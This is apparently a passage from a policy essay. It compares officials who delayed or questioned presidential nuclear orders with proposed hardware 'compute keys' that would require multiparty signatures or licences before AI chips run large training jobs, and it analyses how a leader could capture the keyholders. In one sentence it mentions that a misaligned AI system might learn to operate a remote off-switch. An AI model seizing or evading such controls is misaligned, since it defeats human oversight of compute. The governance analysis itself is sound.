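It also depended on an unusually weak president and an unusually stubborn secretary. Watergate had left Schlesinger largely free to run the Pentagon as he liked, and the OSD Historical Office observes that he lost this independence when Ford took office. A president in full control of his administration would probably have noticed his defense secretary making private arrangements with the chiefs, and might not have appointed such a man at all.

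A secretary who can quietly delay an improper order can also delay a proper one. If the Soviet Union had attacked on 8 August, an officer told to treat White House orders with suspicion might have lost minutes he needed. The instruction would also have been hard to reconcile with predelegation, which was meant for commanders who could not reach Washington. Nobody outside the Pentagon could review Schlesinger's judgment that Nixon was the danger, or notice if it was wrong.

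Schlesinger also clashed with Ford over orders. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, and Ford ordered four waves of air strikes. Kissinger later wrote that the first wave dropped no bombs, although Schlesinger had reported it "completed," and that the fourth never took place. Kissinger was Schlesinger's rival, but Ford also came to believe that Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders. If they were right, a defense secretary can obstruct a president's order when carrying it out takes hours and involves many people. A nuclear launch is faster and involves fewer people. Ford dismissed Schlesinger in November 1975, after a further quarrel over the defense budget.

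## Other occasions when officials questioned or resisted nuclear orders

Unlike Schlesinger, who prepared for an order that never came, Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defense secretary, received one. In October 1969 Nixon told him to put American nuclear forces on higher alert, and Laird tried to delay it. This is the only case in this section in which a president is known to have given an order. The others involve a trainee's question, a meeting called by a general, and an unconfirmed story told by a podcast guest.

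### The October 1969 alert

Nixon hoped Soviet leaders would notice the alert, worry that he might do something rash in Vietnam, and press North Vietnam to make concessions at the Paris peace talks. He called this approach the madman theory. According to the historians Burr and Kimball (2015), who reconstructed the episode from declassified papers, the alert replaced a bombing and mining campaign that Nixon had planned for early November and then dropped.

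Nixon raised the matter with Laird on the evening of 6 October. *Memorandum From the Senior Military Assistant, National Security Council Staff (Haig)* is the White House's record of what happened next. Haig wrote it a week later for Kissinger, then the national security adviser. On 7 October the Pentagon sent a summary of an air defense exercise it had already approved, which Haig called "not responsive to the President's instruction." Haig gave Laird's military assistant a list of criteria. The measures had to be visible to the Soviets without seeming threatening, and should not cost much or require the allies' agreement. The Pentagon proposed seven measures, and Nixon approved five on 9 October.

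By 13 October the Pentagon had ordered three of the five measures. It was holding back the other two, shadowing Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam and dispersing aircraft with nuclear weapons to other bases, because of their cost and wider implications. Haig complained that a third measure, keeping more bombers ready on the ground, had not happened either. Cost was a clever objection because the White House had asked for cheap measures. Laird never openly refused. In his 11 October memorandum to Nixon, the Defense Department's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969), he reported that actions were under way "as you directed."

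Laird also had a serious reason to delay the alert. The Pentagon was about to hold High Heels, a worldwide rehearsal of its nuclear war procedures. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the Soviets might intercept a mock message about using nuclear weapons while they watched real American forces go on alert. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited the exercise to officials in the Washington area.

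The alert began on 13 October, the date Kissinger had recommended, and ran until 30 October. Kissinger and Haig got the ship shadowing restored, and on 20 October an American destroyer followed a Soviet merchant ship toward Haiphong. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked commanders around the world to suggest further measures. He sent Laird the resulting list (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, 1969), Laird concurred, and the White House approved it.

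The list included flights by nuclear-armed B-52 bombers, which do not appear among the measures Haig was pursuing. Suri writes in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that eighteen of them raced toward the Soviet border on 27 October, but the Strategic Air Command's order put them in an orbit over eastern Alaska.

Laird's delays therefore postponed some measures by a few days and stopped none of the important ones. He may have accomplished more by arguing openly. On 8 October he sent Nixon a severe critique of the military's plan to bomb North Vietnam, and Burr and Kimball think it very likely influenced Nixon's decision to drop the campaign.

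Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge Nixon's nuclear alert both ineffective and dangerous. They write in the abstract that officials "actively fought against, sometimes manipulated or ignored" his orders. They also found that some commanders carried out their orders more vigorously than necessary, in ways that suited their own organizations. A president's weak control over his subordinates can make an alert either more or less dangerous.

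The sources are good and include dated memoranda from both the White House and the Pentagon. The alert stayed secret until Hersh described it in a book in 1983. The National Security Archive requested Wheeler's file in 1994, but the government declassified it only in August 2002 (Burr and Kimball 2002, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*).

Laird's motive is less certain. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) quotes a press article in which Sagan said Laird made excuses in the hope that Nixon would forget the order. The memoranda contain the excuses but don't mention this hope. Haig thought the main problem was that nobody at the Pentagon understood the urgency. There is some support for his view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, which reports that Wheeler wrote to Laird a week after the alert ended that they did not know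 its objectives. But Laird had opposed an earlier bluff that spring, when the White House had the Navy rehearse mining North Vietnam's harbors, so he probably disliked this one too.

### Major Hering's question

In October 1973 Blair, the Minuteman launch officer who later wrote about the eight zeros, was on duty in an underground launch center in Montana. Around midnight, the Pentagon sent him and his crewmate an emergency message to prepare to fire their missiles. Senior officials had raised the alert during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, while Nixon slept (Blair 2020, *Loose Cannons*). The message was authentic, but the crew had no way to know who had made the decision or why.

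At about the same time, Major Harold Hering was training for the same job at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. After a class he asked his instructor what checks existed on a president who gave a launch order. Hering told Radiolab (2017) that the instructor told him to put the question in writing.

The Air Force took Hering out of missile training although he had neither received nor refused a launch order. It held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the president had good grounds for an order. Hering kept asking, and the Air Force forced him to retire.

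Later accounts usually say that Hering asked whether the president was sane. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by Ron Rosenbaum, asks how a crewman can know that an order is lawful and "comes from a sane president." In the letter he read aloud on Radiolab, Hering expressed a narrower doubt, about whether he might someday have to launch "as a result of an invalid, unlawful order." Wellerstein, who helped Radiolab with the episode, writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that they worked to establish the exact question because four decades had passed. Hering's letter and forced retirement are solid evidence that he asked and lost his career, but his recollection of the classroom conversation has less support.

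The wording matters because the codes answer half of Hering's written question. They rule out an invalid order but not an unlawful one.

The Air Force had a reason for its position, since a crew that stops to investigate the president's reasons will be late. But it did more than tell Hering that he would have to rely on others to judge the order. It removed him after he told his superiors about his doubts in peacetime, and it kept trainees who had no doubts or did not mention them. This gave other officers with doubts a reason to hide them, which would leave the Air Force knowing less about how its crews would behave.

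### General Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Trump had twelve days left in office, and there is no evidence that he had proposed a nuclear strike.

In an unclassified memorandum for Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley (2021) wrote that he told Pelosi the president alone can authorize the launch of nuclear weapons but "doesn't launch them alone," and repeatedly assured her there was no chance of an illegal launch. By his account, he then called in the vice chairman, the watch officer from the Pentagon's command center and several senior staff officers to go over the procedures. He also told Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller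 about Pelosi's call.

*Peril*, a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa published that September, made the meeting sound like a plan to stop Trump. In the book, Milley told the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone said to them, reminded them that he was part of it, and made each of them confirm they understood. Milley denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command. Both accounts include the meeting and a discussion of the procedure, but they differ on what he wanted the officers to do if an order arrived without him. No written record of his exact words is public.

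The book also described two calls that Milley made to General Li Zuocheng of the Chinese army. According to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), the book called them secret and claimed that Milley had promised to warn Li of an American attack. In his Senate testimony of 28 September, transcribed in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), Milley said that intelligence suggested the Chinese feared an attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that his job was to tell the Chinese none was coming. He also testified that eight people joined the call of 30 October 2020 and eleven joined the call of 8 January, and that he told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the second call soon after it ended.

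A call with that many participants would have been hard to keep secret. Milley also offered the senators his phone logs, emails and witnesses so they could check his account. But he was defending his job, and Miller said publicly that he had not authorized the January call, which Milley said Miller's staff had helped to coordinate. Milley's testimony is good evidence of who was on the calls but weaker evidence of his intentions.

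In his memorandum, Milley wrote that a "decision conference is required" to verify a president's order. The participants would include the defense secretary, the chairman and a lawyer, and they would discuss "legality and proportionality." This seems to conflict with Blair's description of a president who consults for as long or as briefly as he likes. The requirement appears to rest on presidential directives and Pentagon documents, most of them classified, and a president can change a directive. Milley also mentioned a plan, signed by Trump, under which the president's communications with commanders pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed." No participant in the conference has a veto, so Milley's assurance to Pelosi that an illegal launch was impossible depended on people objecting and on the president listening to them.

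Trump left office on 20 January 2021 without ordering a strike. The Washington Times (2021) reported that some Republicans called for Milley to resign when the book came out, but he stayed until his term ended in 2023. On the last morning of his presidency, in January 2025, Joe Biden pardoned Milley before any charges were brought. Within days Trump's new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, took away Milley's security detail and ordered an inquiry into his conduct.

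### The April 2026 story about General Caine

In April 2026, during the war with Iran, a story spread that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes at an emergency meeting and that General Dan Caine, the current chairman, had stopped him. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, told it on a podcast on 20 April. IBTimes UK's *Who Is General Dan Caine?* traces the story to that podcast and reports nearly two million views on X.

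Johnson may have been repeating a rumor that was already online. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found a post on X from 19 April, the day before the podcast, claiming that Caine had refused, invoked military law and stormed out. In a separate check, Lead Stories reported that Johnson later wrote on his blog that there was no confirmation.

The White House denied both that Trump had asked for the codes and that Caine had intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *White House Denies Claim Trump Sought Access To Nuclear Codes*. Snopes, a fact-checking site, found neither the alleged meeting on the president's public calendar nor any news reports supporting it, according to AlterNet's *Insider claims Trump demanded 'nuclear codes' in April in refuted claim*. Snopes also noted that Caine had publicly supported the war.

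Nobody has offered any evidence for the story, which is a better reason to set it aside than these rebuttals are. Johnson did not claim to have been in the room, and no participant has come forward. The rebuttals are weaker because a White House would deny such a story whether or not it was true, and an emergency meeting about nuclear weapons might not appear on a public calendar.

The story also gets the procedure wrong, since a president carries his own codes. A chairman who wanted to stop a launch would have to persuade the president or tell the officers in the war room to disobey.

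### Officers who say they would refuse, and officers who can be replaced

Kehler told the Senate in 2017 that he would have questioned an order he thought illegal. A few days later General John Hyten, who then ran Strategic Command, went further at a security conference in Halifax, Nova Scotia. He said he would tell the president that such an order was illegal, and he expected that the president would ask what would be legal and that they would then work out other options.

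Hyten was describing a conversation with a reasonable president, and he did not explain what he would do if the president insisted. He was also talking only about illegal orders. At a 2021 hearing, a senator asked Milley why he had not resigned after the president rejected his advice on Afghanistan. Milley answered that the country does not want generals choosing which orders to accept. If other officers share that view, they would probably carry out a lawful nuclear order that they considered reckless.

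Dismissals since 2025 show what can happen to officers whom a president does not want. On the evening of 21 February 2025, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Hegseth announced that he was replacing the head of the Navy, the Air Force's second-ranking officer and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Days later Hegseth explained that he did not want lawyers who would act as roadblocks to a commander in chief's orders. In April Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the National Security Agency, which makes the nuclear codes.

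None of these officers is known to have been dismissed over nuclear weapons. But the dismissals show that a president can remove the chairman and several senior lawyers in one evening without Senate approval, and that their work continues under deputies. The vice chairman stood in for Brown until the Senate confirmed Caine in April. Caine had retired as a three-star general and had held none of the posts that the law normally requires of a chairman, so Trump used his power to waive the requirement.

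Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with the independent legal advice of the services' top lawyers, but it did not keep those lawyers in their posts. The Atomic Energy Commission's members had stronger formal protection. New lawyers could matter long before a crisis because they review attack plans in advance. If a president appoints lawyers who approve a doubtful plan, a commander who later objects to it will have to contradict them.

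Reminding service members of their duty to refuse illegal orders has also become riskier. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence agencies released a video telling troops they could refuse such orders. Trump called this seditious. The Defense Department then tried to reduce the retirement rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain, but a federal judge temporarily blocked the attempt in February 2026.

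A president can choose his officials, but that does not guarantee they will obey him. Nixon picked both Laird and Schlesinger, and Trump picked Milley. Of the three, however, only Laird was responding to a presidential order, and he complied.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What a president ordered, or others feared | Who resisted, and how | What followed | Quality of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
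| October 1969 | Nixon ordered a worldwide nuclear alert | Laird sent inadequate replies and sought a postponement | The alert went ahead and grew | Strong on events, weaker on Laird's motive |
| 1973 | Hering feared an unlawful launch order | Hering asked a question in training, then in writing | The Air Force forced him to retire | Strong on the letter, weaker on the classroom conversation |
| January 2021 | Pelosi feared that Trump would launch | Milley reviewed the procedures with his staff | No order came; Trump's officials later acted against Milley | Good on the meeting and calls, disputed on their purpose |
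| April 2026 | Trump allegedly tried to use the codes | Caine allegedly stopped him | The White House denied it | No corroboration |

Four cases, one of them probably fictional, are too few to estimate how often officials resist or how often they succeed. The sample is also skewed because some cases are more likely to become public than others. An official who talked a president out of a nuclear strike would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and the papers might stay classified for decades, as Wheeler's did. Laird's delays are on record partly because they annoyed Haig, who wrote them down, and there might be no memorandum if Nixon had let the matter drop.

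Failures to object can also go unrecorded. An officer who thought an alert or a threat was reckless but carried it out without complaint would leave no trace of his doubts. Hering is known because he insisted on an answer, and no one can count the trainees who wondered the same thing and kept quiet.

Even a well-documented case can support opposite conclusions. The Hudson Institute's *Decision Time* discusses a similar difficulty with missile attack false alarms, which Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls." When operators recognize a false alarm in time, one analyst can conclude that the safeguards worked and another that they nearly failed. Similarly, Milley's meeting might show that senior officers stay alert to an improper order, or that in January 2021 the chairman did not trust the ordinary procedure to work without a reminder.

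No president is known to have ordered a nuclear attack since August 1945, and no American officer is known to have refused a president's order to launch. The closest documented comparison is the alert of 1969, which took a week to begin. In that time Laird could ask for clarification, object to the cost and propose another date, but after a launch order he would have had only minutes.

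## How a compute key would work

The largest AI training runs take months, so anyone who had to approve one could study the plan first, unlike an officer who receives a launch order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only a few companies can attempt such a run, and each does so once or twice a year. He suggests that these runs might one day need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches already do. A compute key would build that requirement into the hardware.

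### From a request to a running chip

The designs rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers called a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. A chip that stores only public keys can therefore verify an approval but not issue one.

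Suppose that a company wants to train a model on 50,000 chips for three months, and that three of five keyholders must approve. No single proposal covers every step, but combining them gives roughly this sequence:

1. The company sends the keyholders a description of the run, including the chips, the amount of computation, the dates and its evidence that the run is safe enough.
2. The chips generate a new random number, called a nonce, as a challenge, and the company passes it on to the keyholders.
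3. Each keyholder who agrees signs a message containing the challenge and the terms of the approval.
4. The company returns the signed message to the chips, which check that the challenge is their own and that at least three signatures match the public keys they store.
5. The chips start work and count it against the approved amount. When the amount or the time runs out, they stop or slow down.

Because of the challenge, the company can use each approval only once, whereas a PAL's code works until someone changes it. The chips do not need a permanent internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes licenses that the hardware checks offline and a regulator renews whenever a connection or a physical delivery is possible.

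The signatures show that the keyholders approved the run, but not that they understood it. Sastry and colleagues consider this a separate problem, because keyholders need details to judge a run and some of those details are trade secrets. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company might use one to prove some claims about a planned run while keeping its methods private.

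### Approving one run or licensing the chip

The compute key comes from a shared "start switch" that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 and called multiparty control. The parties sign to approve a particular job before it begins. The same paper described a second scheme, easily confused with the first, that would license the chip itself. A regulator would renew the license periodically, and the chip's producer would administer it. If the license expired, the chip would stop working or run more slowly.

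The two schemes differ most when keyholders change their minds. If a single approval covers a three-month run and the keyholders learn something alarming in the second month, they cannot use the key to stop the run. If the chips need a new license every week, the keyholders can decline to renew it and the run will end within a week. A lapsing license also works on offline chips, which would never receive an order to stop.

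But a lapsed license affects everything the chip does, including work nobody objects to. If the keyholders are unreachable or lose their private keys, the chips stop, so in Feaver's terms the system fails impotent. Sastry and colleagues warn that disabling chips remotely could cause large financial losses and sometimes endanger people, and they would limit such controls to cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

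Several designs try to make expiry less drastic. According to Ansari, a proposal from the policy research organization RAND would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a "baseline ruleset", a list of uses that would remain available without a license, such as jobs on small clusters of chips. The report compares the ruleset to a bill of rights because it would limit what the licensing authority could take away. The ruleset would also be hard to correct if it contained a mistake. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes controls that slow a chip by degrees, arguing that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system.

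An approval can also be narrow or broad. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a license names a model, a computing budget and a period of time. People decide on the license slowly, once per model generation, and the chip enforces the budget on every use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a stricter system in which chips run only code that an international authority has certified, such as code that runs one named model on one type of server.

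### Thousands of switches or one guard

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed circuit design. It proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block would perform a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, only while it had a usage allowance. The allowance would start at zero when the chip was switched on, rise when the block received a valid license, and fall by one with each operation. At zero the block would stop, and the chip's calculations would go wrong. A data center that lost power would therefore need new licenses before it could resume.

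The blocks would take up very little of a chip. Petrie cites a signature-checking circuit that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million of them, or 0.5 percent. Ansari thinks 40,000 looks tight once the blocks include the protections used in payment cards, but even blocks several times larger would leave most of the chip free.

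Each challenge would be 128 bits long, so a repeat would be extremely unlikely. Petrie puts the chance that a new challenge matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, assuming 36 trillion previous licenses. But his inputs, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day for five years, give only 3.65 trillion licenses, so he overstates the chance about tenfold.

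Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret private project, with perhaps $1 billion to spend, from using large numbers of chips without permission. He treats a government that has the chips as a harder case. In his basic design, a license allows a certain amount of computing for any purpose. He does not cover how the people issuing licenses would make their decisions, and he leaves approval of particular models or jobs to future work. He suggests that several parties jointly control the signing keys, mainly to guard against theft.

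*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie and three colleagues, proposes putting the check in a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and have access to all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. It could therefore apply different rules to different jobs, such as requiring signatures only for training runs above a certain size. The paper describes licenses that would need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them.

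The processor would also block the chip unless it installed new firmware (its built-in software) at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. This would let governments change the rules as AI changed. No one could change Petrie's hardwired public keys once the chip was made.

Ansari writes that Petrie's design benefits from having many blocks, but they are exposed across the chip. A single enclosed processor would be easier to protect, but the whole system would depend on it. He also notes that no published work addresses how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the processor.

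### What exists and what needs research

Different parts of a compute key fall into different classes of Ansari's April 2026 survey.

| Class | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud companies cutting off a customer; physical inspection of data centers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chips that report their identity and state, using existing security features |
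| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Off-switches inside chips; guarantee processors; licenses enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear way to build it | Signatures from several parties before a training run |

Some components of a compute key are already on the market. Nvidia's H100 chip can check that its firmware carries a valid signature, produce a signed report on its own state, and count the calculations it performs. Engineers built these features for other purposes, mainly to let cloud customers run private work on shared machines. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute has used similar features in a pilot program to test AI models confidentially. A large training run uses thousands of chips. Ansari reported that the versions of these features on AI chips did not yet support work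 spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

Much of the cryptography is also well established, but putting it into chips and deciding how the keyholders will operate are harder. Ansari's open questions about shared approval include who chooses the keyholders, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one does not respond.

He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to become widespread. Had the work begun when his survey appeared, the new chips would become widespread between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Chips sold in the meantime would remain in use without a lock.

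The most visible steps since the survey have tracked chips rather than licensed them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to adopt a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which confirms what chips a company holds and their location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

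Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The methods it allows include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), companies attesting to the location of their chips, and chips signaling their own location. None of these methods would require anyone's approval before a chip ran a job. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

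Even chip tracking has been contentious. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A system that can stop a chip would need much more testing than one that only locates it, since a fault could shut down legitimate work.

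### Three of five and four of five

Suppose a job needs signatures from k of n keyholders, and a leader controls c of the n keyholders. He can start the job alone if c is at least k, because his own people can supply every signature. He can block it alone if c is greater than n − k, because fewer than k other keyholders are left to sign.

With five keyholders, the leader needs the following numbers:

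| Signatures needed (k) | Keyholders he needs to start a job alone | Keyholders he needs to block a job alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers in each row add up to six, or n + 1, so requiring another signature makes it harder for a leader to start a job but easier for him to block one.

If a job needs approval from three of five keyholders and the leader controls two, he can neither approve nor block a job on his own. The other three can together approve a job over his objection or refuse one he wants. If he gains control of a third keyholder, he can run his own projects and stop everyone else's.

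If a job needs signatures from four of the five keyholders, a leader who controls two of them can block any job but cannot start one. The other three can also block any job, but need a signature from one of his two to start one. Even if he controls three, he needs a fourth to start a job.

The bottom row is the rule Sastry and colleagues described. It protects best against a leader who wants to start a dangerous project, but it lets any single keyholder block every project. A Minuteman squadron, in which any two of five crews can launch, follows the second row.

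Whether to require three or four of the five signatures depends partly on what the signatures approve. If they approve only new training runs, requiring four is a precaution with fairly minor drawbacks. A leader with the support of two keyholders could hold up new projects, but the chips would keep doing other work. If the signatures renew a license for the chips, the same two keyholders could shut down every chip the system covers by declining to sign.

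A system could require different numbers of signatures for different purposes. If a large training run needed four of five signatures and a routine license needed two, a leader would have to control four keyholders to start a large run or stop routine work, but only two to block a large run. This works only if the hardware can distinguish large runs from routine work. A guarantee processor is supposed to do that, but Petrie's basic blocks cannot.

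Adding keyholders also helps. With seven keyholders and four required signatures, a leader needs four people for either power. But seven keyholders who are independent of one another may be harder to find than five.

Vacancies also make approval harder. If two of the five posts are empty and the rule still requires three signatures, the remaining three holders must all agree, so a leader who controls one of them can block any approval. Under a four-of-five rule, two vacancies would make approval impossible.

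### Who else must be trusted

The arithmetic assumes that the chips check signatures correctly and store the right public keys. That depends on several parties who are not keyholders.

The chip designer draws the circuits that check the signatures and decides what happens when the check fails. The factory has to build what the designer drew. Petrie recommends independent audits of the design, and taking apart a sample of finished chips to see whether they match it. Someone also has to create the keys, give each keyholder the right one and keep no copies.

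The firmware signer decides what software the chip will accept. For existing chips, this is usually the company that sells the hardware, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it may be possible to transfer the role to a chosen verifier. The role matters a great deal if the system's rules can change. A company that could issue updates alone could reduce the required signatures from four to one, so the system would in effect depend on that company's approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* addresses this by requiring several key governments, or a large majority of participating governments, to sign each update.

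The data center operator has custody of the chips. It relays the challenges and approvals, and the keyholders may depend on it for an accurate description of the job. It can also stop the chips without anyone's signature. According to *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, said that shutting off AI in a single building or data center "could be trivially easy", for example by cutting the power. A threshold limits who can start a job, but it doesn't prevent the operator, or someone the operator obeys, from turning off the chips.

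## Whether a government-held compute key could resist one leader

A threshold rule fixes how many signatures a job needs, but a leader who can choose, instruct or dismiss the signers may still be able to collect that many. In American nuclear practice, leaders have done all three. The permissive action link, the precedent most often cited for a shared compute key, also works differently from such a key.

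### What a PAL does and does not require

Sastry and colleagues use PALs to argue that sharing control of a start switch is less drastic than it sounds. They write that PALs "require multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon, and they credit this requirement with reducing malicious use and making people more accountable.

Anyone who enters the correct code can open a permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, no matter how many people know the code. On some early locks, two people could each learn half of the code, but the lock did not require them to.

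In the American system, joint consent comes from separate rules, mainly the two-person rule, and those rules stop short of the president.

More than one headquarters holds the unlock codes for PALs, so they follow something close to a one-of-n rule, under which a leader needs only one holder to cooperate. The switch that Sastry and colleagues describe needs every party's signature, which is the hardest rule for a leader to satisfy. The best nuclear precedent for that switch is the Thor missile in Britain, which needed both an American key and a British one. This precedent is less reassuring than the PAL appears to be, because it covered only sixty missiles, lasted about five years and never faced a real launch order.

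The paper also mentions a simpler version, in which a single "governing third party" controls the switch. PALs are a good precedent, because the government would hold the code and companies the chips, much as American headquarters held the codes for bombs on allied aircraft. The lock would restrain the companies and add to the power of whoever held the code.

This mistake does not refute the proposal. Its inventors call it speculative, would consider it only in extreme cases, and warn that controls on compute could help to "entrench authoritarian regimes." But a president can use a nuclear weapon without anyone else's consent, and the comparison could leave a reader believing that such consent is already required and that a compute key would extend a check that has worked for sixty years.

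### How a key could hold a leader back

A president might want an AI model that can monitor his domestic opponents, and want to keep the project secret until it works. In late 2026 he would need money, chips and willing engineers, but no regulator would have to approve the training run. If every large cluster of chips had a key that required signatures from three of five keyholders, he would also need three of them to sign.

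Collecting them would take time, and Belfield notes that the run itself would tie up a large share of a company's computing power for months. That is long enough for other institutions to act. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, and he gave the mills back. A court that moved equally fast could stop a three-month training run before it finished, but no court could rule on a missile launch in time.

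The signatures would also leave a record, because each approval would be a dated message that named the job, and the official who signed it could not plausibly deny signing. Historians still disagree about what Schlesinger told the chiefs in 1974, partly because nobody has produced a written instruction. With a log of approvals, a congressional committee could call each signer and ask what he had known about the project. The log would not show who had told the officials to sign, and it would be useful only if someone outside the president's control had a copy, because he could classify the original.

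A key would bring more people into the decision and allow them to ask questions. Major Hering lost his career because the Air Force did not think a launch officer needed to know the reasons for an order. A keyholder's job would be to know the reasons, so a president who wanted a signature would have to give some account of the project to the holder, and probably to the holder's lawyers and technical staff. Any of them could resign in protest or talk to a reporter.

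Finally, the chips would be off by default. A keyholder who objects to a training run only has to do nothing, like the RAF officer who leaves his key unturned, whereas an officer who objects to a launch has to stop something already under way and cannot do it alone. If approval expired every week, the leader would need consent each time. If the holders had a 95 percent chance of renewing it each week, the chance that they would renew it every time for thirteen weeks would be about 51 percent (0.95^13). The true figure would probably be higher, because officials who signed last week have already accepted the project and would find it awkward to explain a change of mind.

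These checks help most against a leader who is in a hurry or who did not choose his officials. They would somewhat delay a patient leader with his own people in place and make it harder for him to act in secret.

### How a key could serve him

A president would have four ways to control a key whose holders worked for the government.

The president would appoint the officials who hold the key. The Senate might have to confirm his choices, but he could look for candidates who shared his views, and over a term or two he could fill most of the posts.

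He could remove them, or let them know that he might.

The president could direct the keyholders without removing anyone. He could order them to treat a category of projects as safe, and officials who believed he was entitled to give that order would sign in good conscience. Congress might even write this power into law, as it did in 1946 when it let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver bombs to the armed forces.

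A president could also get around the key by declaring an emergency. A law creating a compute key would almost certainly include an exception for national defense, because legislators would not want a missing signature to delay an urgent military project. The president would normally decide whether an emergency existed. Since 1950 the Defense Production Act has let presidents make companies put defense orders ahead of other work, and a president could argue that this power covers time on a company's chips. The government might also exempt its own machines. Sastry and colleagues point out that military data centers are especially sensitive to disclosure, which is a legitimate reason to keep inspectors and keyholders out, but the exemption would leave the key controlling everyone's compute except the president's.

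These powers would weaken the key as a restraint, but a more serious objection is that the key would give the president a power he lacks now. A keyholder who can approve a training run can also refuse one, so a president who controlled enough keyholders could hold up every company's next model. He could then offer to have his officials approve a company's commercial run if it trained the model he wanted, which would let him use a veto to direct what companies build. PALs also added to the president's power, though on a smaller scale.

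A president could also stop everyone else more easily than he could start a project of his own. Under a three-of-five rule, he needs three willing signers to start a run, but he can prevent all runs by dismissing three holders and leaving their posts empty.

Sastry and colleagues recognize much of this danger. They write that control over computation is now fairly widely distributed, and that concentrating it has historical parallels in governments that suppressed dissent and made poor economic decisions. They expect powerful groups, including companies, to try to use the state's control for their own ends. They also point out that a remote off-switch is a target, and that criminals or even a misaligned AI system might learn to operate it. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving such controls for risks that justify acting in advance, and attaching "substantive and procedural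 safeguards." They do not specify safeguards against a head of government.

### Replacing the people who refuse

A keyholder gives much less protection if the leader can replace him. Suppose, for illustration, that any official has a 30 percent chance of complying with an improper demand. Nobody has the data to estimate the real figure.

If one official holds the key and the leader cannot replace him, the leader succeeds with probability 0.3. If the leader can dismiss anyone who refuses and try up to five officials in all, he fails only if all five refuse. The probability of that is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so his chance of success is about 0.83. If three people must all sign and the leader cannot replace any of them, he succeeds with probability 0.3³, or 0.027.

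| Who must sign | Can the leader replace them? | Chance he gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| One official | No | 0.30 |
| One official | Yes, up to five people in the post | 0.83 |
| All of three officials | No | 0.027 |
| All of three officials | Yes, up to five people in each post | 0.58 |
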